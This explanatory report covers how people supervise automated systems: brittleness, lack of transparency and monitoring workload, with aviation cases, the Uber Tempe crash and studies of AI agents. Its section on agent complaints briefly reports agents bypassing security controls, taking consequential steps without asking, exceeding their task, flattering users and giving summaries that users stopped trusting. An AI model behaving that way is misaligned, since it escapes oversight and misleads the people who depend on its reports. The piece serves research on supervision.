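# Brittleness, Lack of Transparency and Monitoring Workload in Automated Systems Supervised by People

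## What it means to supervise an automated system

Automated systems fly aircraft, run power stations and control factory processes, but a person still watches most of them and can step in. Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, have long had three complaints about this arrangement. The automation fails abruptly outside the situations its designers had in mind (brittleness), it does not show what it is doing or why (lack of transparency, or opacity), and watching it is demanding work (monitoring workload).

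On 4 November 2010, an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed during the climb out of Singapore and threw debris through the aircraft. The A380 has a monitoring computer that displays each fault and lists the actions the pilots should take in response. The crew worked through its alerts for more than 90 minutes. These included degraded engines, failed electrical systems, partial loss of the ailerons, brake faults and fuel faults. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, recount that the display often directed the pilots to actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. The crew eventually set the list aside and asked which systems still worked, which allowed them to plan a landing, and they landed safely. The computer could not assess the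 situation as a whole and adapt its instructions, so the crew spent a good part of their effort managing a device that was meant to help them.

### Supervisory control

Automation is the use of a machine to perform a function that a person used to perform or could perform. This definition follows Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who noted that what counts as automation therefore changes over time. Few people now think of lift doors as automation, for example, though lifts once had operators. The definition also covers artificial intelligence. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force, treats AI as highly capable automation for perceptual and cognitive tasks, and therefore applies to it some 40 years of research on older machines.

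A supervisor is anyone who watches an automated system, judges its output and can intervene, whatever their job title. The engineer Thomas Sheridan did the most to make this role a subject of study. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the term "supervisory control" by comparing the computer to a manager's staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff translate them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. How closely the manager must be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are.

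In the strict sense, a person supervises a computer by setting initial conditions for it, adjusting it now and then and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop. An autopilot that holds altitude, for example, measures the altitude, compares the reading with the target, moves the control surfaces and measures again. The broader sense also includes a computer that only condenses masses of data into a display, or that expands a short command into detailed actions without immediate feedback on the result. The Qantas monitoring computer fits this broader sense because it condensed data and gave advice while the pilots acted. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the two kinds can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer and may not know whether it is checking the effects of its own actions.

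A supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. These five steps form a cycle, with feedback at different speeds. Monitoring alternates with small adjustments at very short intervals, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and lessons reach the planning stage after long delays. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated note, adds diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. In the 1984 report's simplest example, a lift operator who sees a passenger about to enter must judge whether to override the automatic closing and press the "door open" button before the doors shut.

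Unlike the staff in the office analogy, an automated system cannot answer for what it does. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett says that a person can delegate authority to an autonomous system, and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. The supervisor is therefore responsible for what somebody else's software does.

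### Stages and degree of automation

The amount of work left for the supervisor depends on which parts of the task the machine has taken over. In 2000 Parasuraman and Sheridan, with the psychologist Christopher Wickens, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. To water a vegetable bed, for example, somebody must find out how dry the soil is, work out whether it will dry out before the next rain, decide to water for twenty minutes tonight, and open the tap. A moisture probe with a dial automates the information gathering. Software that combines the probe's readings with a weather forecast automates the analysis. If the software also chooses when and how long to water, it automates the decision. A motorised valve automates the action.

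The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does across these stages. An older scale, by Sheridan and William Verplank, ranked systems on a single line of ten levels, whereas the four stages allow a designer to automate analysis heavily and leave action to the person. Automation can also vary within a stage. Jay Shively's *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)* (2021), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguishes software that offers the operator several options, software that announces a solution and executes it unless the operator vetoes it, and software that executes a solution and informs the operator. In the garden, these would be an app that proposes three watering plans, one that announces it will water at nine unless the gardener cancels, and one that waters and reports that it has.

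Each step up the scale removes some of a person's work and some of their contact with the task. A gardener holding a hose notices a blocked pipe immediately because the water stops. The owner of a fully automatic system may not notice until the plants wilt, unless the system has a flow sensor. For this reason, "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation", which presents the four-stage model, recommends that designers choose the degree of automation chiefly by its effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the seriousness of its errors are secondary criteria.

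Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models, which rest on a theory of how people process information, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also share his frustration that the models' predictions differ from what observers see in real operations. The stages are safest as a vocabulary for describing what a machine does. A claim that a given degree of automation will have a given effect on the supervisor needs separate evidence.

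### Situation awareness and calibrated reliance

To intervene well, a supervisor has to know what is going on. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account of this knowledge, called situation awareness, and divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what comes next. The Qantas pilots had trouble with the second level. Their alerts supplied far more facts than they could use, and they had to combine dozens of separate faults into one picture of which parts of the aircraft still worked. They needed that picture to anticipate how a landing would go.

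People who oversee a system tend to have lower situation awareness than people who do the same task by hand. According to the National Academies, this difference leads to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching are slower to notice that something is wrong and then slower to understand it.

A supervisor must also decide how far to depend on the machine. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a system and still not use it, for instance because there is too little time to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, rather than exceeding its abilities (overtrust)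 or falling short of them (distrust).

Calibrated reliance means depending on a system in the cases where it is right and not in those where it is wrong. Trust that matches the system's average reliability does not ensure this. Suppose that an advisory system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and that a user who trusts it to exactly that extent follows its advice in 90 per cent of cases, picked at random. The user will follow about nine of the ten wrong answers and reject about nine of the 90 right ones. Lee and See have terms for part of what this user's trust lacks. "Resolution" is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" is how far it attaches to particular functions of the system rather than to the whole system.

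People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance "misuse", and it can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. "Disuse" is the neglect of automation that would have helped. For example, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

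Disuse often starts with false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley blame on designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is when they set the alarm's threshold. If a detector catches 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal checks, and one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, a million checks will produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will miss a real fault when it occurs. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the people involved and leave the operator with the remaining tasks. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so a supervisor's poor reliance on automation may well result from decisions made by designers or managers.

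### Where the complaint comes from

The parts of the complaint are old. Pritchett's version, "Human operators are poor monitors", refers to a 1951 National Research Council report, which Aerospace America says she still considers underappreciated. The other parts were in print by 1984. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" described in 1983 how automation can leave people with harder work than before. A year later, Sheridan and Hennessy observed that in a layered control system the activity at one level is largely hidden from the others. This is efficient in normal operation but makes it very hard to work out the system's state when something goes wrong. They also noted the belief at the time that people were far better than any computer-based controller at handling non-routine circumstances in complex processes, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for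 such circumstances. And they warned that an operator who does not trust the lower levels may spend much more time checking them, until doing the job by hand becomes more efficient.

In July 2021, Shively listed several of these points on a slide headed "Problems with Serial Arrangement". According to the slide, automation is brittle, in that it works well for a range of situations but needs a human for those at the boundary. It is also opaque, because its interfaces often do not help people understand or track it. People's trust in it is miscalibrated. They also lose situation awareness, so recovery from an automation failure often goes worse than it otherwise would.

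In a serial arrangement, the machine sits between the person and the aircraft or plant they control. The person's commands go through the machine, and information about the aircraft or plant comes back the same way. Shively contrasts this with a proposal to treat machines as teammates, in which the person and the machine both deal with the work and exchange information about it. In his version, the person can ask why the system chose one option over another and how sure it is, and can supply facts that it lacks, such as that an alternative airport has poor emergency medical services.

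Sheridan and Hennessy defined supervisory control by the presence of an intelligent computer that mediates between the operator and the process, which Shively lists as a source of problems. They saw the risk and, as a partial remedy, suggested alternate modes that let the supervisor either deal with the details more directly or go through the computer. Shively's contrast explains opacity and lost awareness well, since a person who sees the work only through the machine knows only what the machine passes on. It explains brittleness less well, because a system that cannot handle a situation cannot handle it from any position, though a partner who can also see the work may notice the problem sooner. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, a paper from the same NASA research programme, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues reverse cause and effect, arguing that designers insert people to oversee automation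 because it is brittle or incomplete. Sometimes the engineers knew of a condition but found no way to handle it, and sometimes they never foresaw it. Either way, the person receives the problem when it is at its worst, often with little idea of how it arose.

The National Academies committee held a workshop on 28 and 29 July 2021, and Shively's slides are dated 28 July. The committee's 2022 report separates the machine's faults from their effects on people. It lists brittleness, weak perception in noisy conditions, hidden biases and the lack of any model of cause and effect among the limits of AI, and gives opacity as the reason biases may go undetected. The committee judged that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future". That judgment was based on the systems of 2022 and becomes less relevant with each new generation.

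The effects on people include confusion about what the automation is doing, boredom broken by spikes of work, the out-of-the-loop problem, decisions that copy the machine's errors, and the loss of manual skill. Shively mentions that automation improves workload, at least until the automation fails. According to the National Academies report, mental workload often rises when people move from doing a task to working through automation, and quiet periods end in peaks that overstretch them. Both can be true of the same system at different times. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, point to investments in autonomy at the US Department of Defense that raised operating costs instead of lowering them, and warn that badly integrated technology can require more people, training and expertise.

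The three hazards cause much of a supervisor's miscalibrated trust and loss of situation awareness. Brittleness is a property of the machine, whose performance falls sharply in situations its design or training did not cover. Lack of transparency is a flaw in the interface, which does not let the supervisor know what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Monitoring workload comes from the person's task and is the mental effort of watching, checking and staying ready to intervene.

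## Brittleness: abrupt failure outside familiar situations

A system's competence boundary is the limit of what it can handle acceptably. Every machine has such a limit, but a system is brittle only when its performance drops steeply beyond it.

The garden controller described earlier reads a moisture probe and opens a valve. If its owner tuned it over three dry summers, it may overwater a little in a damp one. The bed grows soggy over a few weeks, and the owner turns the dial down. This gradual degradation gives the owner warning. But many probes sense water electrically, and their readings in frozen soil are much like those in dry soil. With such a probe, the reading drops to "dry" on the first night of hard frost, and the controller floods the bed with water that promptly freezes.

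Brittleness also differs from poor average performance. A rain forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time in every season is poor, but its users know how much to rely on it. Random error is different too, because it doesn't depend on the situation and repetition can average it out. Ten readings from a noisy probe give a better estimate than one, but repetition doesn't help if the probe is frozen, because every reading is wrong in the same direction.

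Software bugs are harder to separate from brittleness. A bug is a departure from what the designers meant the program to do, and the controller in the frost does exactly what its designers meant. But Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, counts bugs, where designers fail to build what they designed, as one of four sources of brittleness. A program without bugs can still be brittle because its designers were unable to foresee a situation, knowingly used too simple a model (to save money or time, or because the technology allowed nothing better), or misjudged how their system would behave.

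### What an average score hides

Suppose two systems each get 99 per cent of cases right, in a workload where 98 per cent of cases are ordinary and 2 per cent are edge cases. The first system gets 1 per cent of every kind of case wrong. The second gets only 0.1 per cent of ordinary cases wrong, but about 45 per cent of edge cases. In 10,000 cases, each makes about 100 errors. If the share of edge cases rises to 20 per cent and these error rates stay the same, the first system still makes about 100 errors, but the second makes about 900.

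| Share of edge cases | Errors by the even system | Errors by the brittle system, ordinary cases | Errors by the brittle system, edge cases | Errors by the brittle system, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 8 | 900 | 908 |

The even system still fails 1 per cent of the time, but the brittle one now fails about 9 per cent, although neither has changed. This could not have been predicted from the original score. A supervisor who audited 500 random cases before the shift would have found about five errors in either system.

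Daily experience is even more misleading than the audit. On ordinary work the brittle system errs once in a thousand cases, a tenth as often as the other system, so its supervisor has good reason to trust it more. That reason disappears when the mix of cases changes, which can happen for mundane reasons, such as a company starting to operate in a second city, winter arriving, or people giving the system harder work because it did the easy work well.

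A brittle system can be much easier to supervise than an evenly unreliable one, but only if a person or the machine itself can recognise edge cases when they arrive. Because the brittle system's errors are concentrated in those cases, checking 200 cases out of 10,000 will catch 90 of the 100 errors, provided that each check finds the error when there is one. To catch 90 errors from the even system, the supervisor would have to check about 9,000 cases.

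### Stretching at the boundary

David Woods, who researches how people and machines think and work together, developed the best-known theory of such boundaries. In his account, designers build from a finite model of a world that keeps changing, so events will keep arriving at the edge of what a system can handle. Besides being competent inside its boundary, a system therefore needs some capacity to stretch when an event pushes it to the edge. Woods came to call this capacity graceful extensibility, and brittleness is the lack of it. *Incidents: Markers of Resilience or Brittleness?* (2006), which Woods wrote with the physician Richard Cook, treats incidents as evidence of how a system behaves near its limits. A near miss can be a sign of either resilience or brittleness.

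The "system" here usually means the machines, people and organisation together. On Qantas Flight 32 the fault-listing computer was well beyond what it could handle, but the flight as a whole was not brittle, because the crew had the skill and time to manage without it. With only ten minutes of fuel, they would not have had that time. Brittleness therefore depends partly on how much spare skill and time surround the machine. A company that installs a brittle machine and then cuts the staff or time around it makes the whole system more brittle than the machine's test results would suggest.

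The theory is hard to use for prediction, because an engineer can measure error rates in advance but can observe a system's capacity to stretch only when something forces it to stretch. It is easy to call a system extensible or brittle once the outcome is known. The theory is most useful as a reason to look for trouble deliberately, by giving people and machines cases that at least one of them cannot handle alone.

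### The person as safety valve

In practice, designers have mostly relied on the person who makes the final decision to handle situations unfamiliar to the system. Smith calls this the typical "safety valve", but Woods doubted in 1985 that it would work.

Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, described a hypothetical computer consultant typical of the time. The program asks for data, the user types them in, the program offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user therefore has to gather data for the machine and filter out its poor solutions. Woods pointed out that very little was known about how well people do this filtering. He asked how much expertise people need to recognize that a situation is beyond the machine's abilities, and whether they can maintain that expertise if the machine does most of the work. He also described a double bind in which the user is responsible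 for the outcome but can only accept or reject the machine's answer. Some users will find reasons to reject everything, while others will stop overriding the machine because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too severe for them.

A user could check the machine's answer by working out their own, but then the machine saves little effort. A machine that stops at the limit of what it can do can also leave the user with a problem harder than the original one. Woods quotes an account of integrated-circuit designers whose software laid out the wiring of a chip but occasionally left five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer had to think through the whole layout from the beginning because they didn't know why the program had put everything else where it did.

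*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) examined these questions in a study of technicians who worked with an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. In a later experiment on flight planning, airline pilots used a machine that gave good advice in some cases and poor advice in one.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, recruited 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot sat at a pair of screens showing weather, routes and fuel figures, and had to decide what an aircraft already in the air should do about a storm ahead. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software. In the first, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out fuel, time and altitude.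 The second could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third did all this and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began. All 30 worked through the same four cases in the same order.

The computer's advice was sound in two of the first three cases, and it clearly helped in the second of these, where headwinds made the southern route around a storm slower than the northern one. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions from the computer, all but one went north.

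The program proved brittle in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some of which rose well above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The program treated the weather forecast as certain. It searched for a route with no forecast turbulence or rain and produced an eastern one that passed between two severe storm cells, in a region where summer storms are notorious for growing without warning. A human planner would be expected to know that forecasts are uncertain and that the gap might close. A western route was better, and the program would find it if a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain.

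One of the ten sketching pilots chose the poor eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who saw the eastern route on the screen from the start. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for these choices. The first and last groups differ by only three pilots, and an exact test comparing them yields a p-value of about 0.3, so chance alone would often produce a gap as wide.

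The researchers asked the pilots to think aloud, and the records show that those who accepted the poor route had not simply obeyed the computer. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one general direction in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them generated the western route but rejected it because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end. They then accepted the eastern route, which was already on the screen, without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it grew. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

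Layton and colleagues therefore regard "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation, and argue that the early suggestion changed what the pilots looked at. In the first case, for example, where the storm was simpler, the sketching pilots had to build their route leg by leg, which made them zoom in on the point where the aircraft would turn south past the storm. There they saw how close the direct path came to it, and six of the ten chose a route that stayed farther away. The 20 pilots in the other groups had access to the same weather data, but 18 of them viewed the computer's complete route on a national map, thought it looked fine, and accepted it.

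That result also surprised the researchers, who had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that this applied to their own first case. They admit that as designers they had made the same oversight as the pilots in the automatic group. This is a small example of a source of brittleness described above, designers misjudging their own system.

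People who do the planning themselves may stay alert to the unusual, but they also make errors, so Layton and colleagues call the extreme form of the argument for manual planning a straw man. One sketching pilot in the third case went round the eastern side of the weather and burned 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Another reached the poor eastern route without the computer's help, by choosing each leg separately and never comparing the two directions as wholes. Making pilots do the work probably protected some of them from the computer's bad advice, but it also deprived them of good advice in the other cases.

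The National Academies still cite the study, along with two others, for the claim that people who oversee a decision aid are more likely to repeat its errors, though the study's own numbers are too small to establish that claim. Smith, reporting on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots, similarly concluded that a poor recommendation shown early in a person's thinking can strongly push that person towards a poor decision. The timing matters for anyone relying on a person to catch a brittle system's errors, because the system's answer usually arrives before the person has formed a view.

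### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a human operator at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

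| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path, or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First radar detection |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch; along the left lane whenever the label holds |
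| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car starts to slow and sounds an alert |

The sensors first detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour, which left several times the distance it needed to stop. The failure was in how the software processed the detections. It predicted an object's path from the usual behaviour of that kind of object and from the object's recent track, but it discarded the earlier track whenever the label changed. Although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new, stationary objects. When a vehicle or bicycle label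 lasted long enough for a track to form, the software predicted that the object would stay in its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and according to the Board the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

A flickering label probably does little harm in ordinary traffic, since a car briefly labeled an "unknown object" keeps driving in its lane. It mattered here because the object was crossing lanes and looked like a mixture of two familiar categories. Each flaw may be tolerable on its own and may not show up in an average over thousands of miles, but together they can make performance drop sharply in an unfamiliar situation.

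Uber's engineers had found that the software often detected emergencies that did not exist, so they deliberately made it hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. This delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. When it ended, even full braking could not prevent the collision, and for that case the software was designed to slow the car gradually and sound an alert. The operator, who had been looking away from the road, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. An attentive operator might well have seen her and braked in time, but only by watching the road, since the car's warning came far too late for anyone to use.

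### Is brittleness a passing defect?

Automated systems may become less brittle as they improve, and predictions of lasting limits have a poor record. Layton and colleagues wrote in 1994 that fully automating tasks like en-route flight planning would be infeasible "for the foreseeable future". The National Academies used the same phrase in 2022 when they judged that AI would stay inadequate in most novel situations. The National Academies gave three reasons. An AI system would over-generalise from its training when it met a new class of situation. Even a system that could learn on the job would need time, repeated experience and feedback, and would perform poorly in the meantime. And a system that only recognised patterns, with no model of cause and effect, could not work out when a lesson applied to a new case.

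The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this. It places a player in small game-like environments without instructions, and the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent, which fitted the 2022 judgement well. The Foundation then recorded 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September, so the 2022 judgement no longer holds as a blanket statement about novelty.

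On the day of that last result the Foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra with a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages its record of what has happened so far. This harness used features that OpenAI had designed for the purpose, and the model scored 99.9 per cent, 37 points higher on the same benchmark. The competence boundary evidently depends on both the model and the software around it, so a supervisor cannot infer it from the model's name. The near-perfect score is also an average over one family of puzzles, and it does not show how the system behaves when a task is unfamiliar in some other way, for example because nobody can say what counts as success.

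A second line of evidence concerns reliability. METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It also publishes the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates in late 2025 were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, with wide margins of error. If the model had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work, a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes:

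289 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 93

The actual figure is less than a third of that. Failure therefore does not depend on length alone. The model fails at some fairly short tasks and succeeds at some long ones, as one would expect of uneven competence. But METR sorts tasks by length, not novelty, so the gap cannot show that the failures occur on unfamiliar tasks. It does show that a supervisor cannot use the headline figure of nearly five hours to decide which half-hour jobs are safe to leave unchecked.

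Benchmarks reveal little about what people encounter in use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' complaints about AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks. They collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find and label the complaints. They found 6,623 instances of failure and sorted them into 23 categories.

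The study concerns how agents behave when people delegate work to them, so it leaves out pure failures of ability, such as coding problems that an agent could not solve. It therefore omits much of what an engineer would call brittleness. The closest category is "environment adaptation failure", in which an agent sticks to a plan that no longer fits the situation. Aviation researchers call the same behaviour in pilots plan continuation error. Environment adaptation failure accounts for 35 of the 6,623 instances, but this is poor evidence that it is rare, for two reasons. The labelling model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found, and when the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the answers were unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit.

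The most common complaint, at 15 per cent of instances, was that agents kept running without making progress. Of the 17 people who rated this category, 11 had experienced it. One user reported that an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. This looks like a familiar kind of brittleness, because the agent had reached a state it could not handle and could neither adapt nor stop.

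Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31 to 21 per cent, while the share about endless running, waste and premature stopping rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents became better at following instructions and that users then gave them larger and more complex tasks. This explanation is a guess, and one share can rise merely because another falls. If it is right, agents could handle more than before, but users kept giving them tasks near the limit of what they could handle. Improved agents would then keep meeting edge cases at roughly the old rate, as in the example of the two systems, where only the mix of work changed.

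The most important result for a supervisor is that users expected to miss the failures they thought most serious, such as agents bypassing security controls or taking consequential steps without asking. Each of the 73 users read scenarios for five of the 23 categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the categories, the two ratings had a rank correlation of −0.61. Failures of manner, such as flattery, are visible in the agent's replies, and most of the users who rated them had encountered them.

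These are opinions about written scenarios from people who use agents constantly, and nobody tested whether they would miss the failures. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice and less serious than did those who only found it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people can only report failures they noticed, so the group that reported experiencing a failure is bound to include few who missed it. One participant whose agent had gone beyond its task now inspects every change before accepting it and no longer trusts the agent's summary of its work.

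## Lack of transparency: what the supervisor cannot see

A supervisor who can see a system nearing its competence boundary has a chance to step in before it fails. Many systems give little warning, so their supervisors discover the boundary only when the system crosses it.

A widely used model of what supervisors need to know comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) used Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to set out what an interface should show about an automated agent at each level. The levels match the three questions that an opaque system leaves unanswered. To answer "what is it doing?", the interface should show the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. To answer "why?", it should show the system's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. To answer "what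 will it do next?", it should show the expected result, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both. For the garden controller, a full answer might be that the valve is open for twenty minutes, that the soil is dry with no rain forecast, and that the bed should stay moist until Thursday unless it turns hot.

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues do not require the levels of information in an interface to do the same. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, not the reasoning. Their aim for transparency is calibrated reliance rather than greater trust, so an honest display should make people trust an unreliable system less. More information also takes longer to read. Shively describes a "Goldilocks" problem, in which too little transparency leaves a pilot confused or misinformed and too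 much overloads the pilot. Experiments are needed to determine whether showing more information improves performance in practice.

### Four meanings of transparency

Supervisors can ask the three questions only about functions they know exist. The questions also don't specify whether the answer should come from a display, a manual or the supervisor's own understanding. People use the word "transparency" for four things that are useful to separate.

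A system's state is visible if the supervisor can see what it is doing now, as when a lamp on the garden controller shows that the valve is open. Its behaviour is predictable if the supervisor can work out what it will do next, which requires knowing its rules as well as seeing the lamp. An explanation gives the reason for a particular decision, for example that the controller opened the valve because no rain was forecast before Friday. Disclosure means that the supervisor knows a function exists. If the controller also drains its pipes when the temperature nears freezing, but the manual doesn't mention this, an owner who finds water on the path in November will look for a leak.

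Each gap needs a different remedy. A better lamp will not help an owner who misunderstands the watering schedule, and a better schedule will not help one who has never heard of the draining routine.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Much of the evidence on predictability comes from airliner cockpits of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Their central computer, the flight management system, can fly a programmed route from shortly after take-off to landing. Its modes are settings that determine which targets it follows and how it responds to the pilot's inputs. Pilots of the time had at least five ways just to change altitude.

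A mode error happens when a person does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. On a word processor, the user makes every mode change and usually sees a mistake immediately. A flight management system also changes mode without a command, for instance when it reaches a target altitude or when the airspeed leaves the safe range, so its supervisor can go wrong by doing nothing. Mode confusion is losing track of which mode is active or what that mode implies. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* separates three sources of it: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what comes next. The usual result is an automation surprise, an action by the system that the supervisor did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

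Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the problem among pilots of the Boeing 737-300. They started from Earl Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, in which roughly 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20 per cent agreed that they did not understand all its modes and features. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline asking for specific incidents, and received 135 replies. Pilots who had incidents to report were probably more likely to answer, so the replies are better evidence of the kinds of trouble than of how often it occurred.

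Thirty-eight reports concerned the logic of automatic climbs and descents, and in 25 of these the pilots could not picture the path that the computer had calculated. Another 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent should begin, it stayed level. By the time the pilots had worked out why, it had slowed from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which drove the speed up to the aircraft's limit and triggered an alert at air traffic control. The pilots could have found the old altitude in the computer's pages, but they had to connect it with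 the missing descent themselves.

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown such cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events and questions chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks.

The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, drives the throttle levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did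 not know its purpose. The researchers also asked how to leave the automatic approach mode close to landing, which pilots might have to do to avoid another aircraft. Only three pilots could name all three ways, and seven knew none.

The researchers also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main display showed this failure by removing some symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display. After the session, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

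These results show that experienced pilots had large gaps in their understanding and often did not know it. Several of the tests, however, were questions about hypothetical events, which pilots might handle better or worse at the controls. The results are also weaker evidence about the cause of the gaps, because Sarter and Woods had no comparison group flying with a better display and so could not separate the effect of a poor interface from that of poor training. They argue that each problem makes the other worse, since weak feedback keeps pilots from discovering what they have misunderstood, and pilots who misunderstand the system have more trouble reading the feedback they get.

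### Too much automation, or too little feedback?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued, in "The 'Problem' with Automation", that the fault lay in poor feedback rather than too much automation. One of his examples was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman imagined that a human copilot doing the same job would have mentioned that the aircraft needed more and more correction to fly straight. The autopilot made the right corrections but didn't alert the crew to them, so a gradual problem seemed sudden to the crew.

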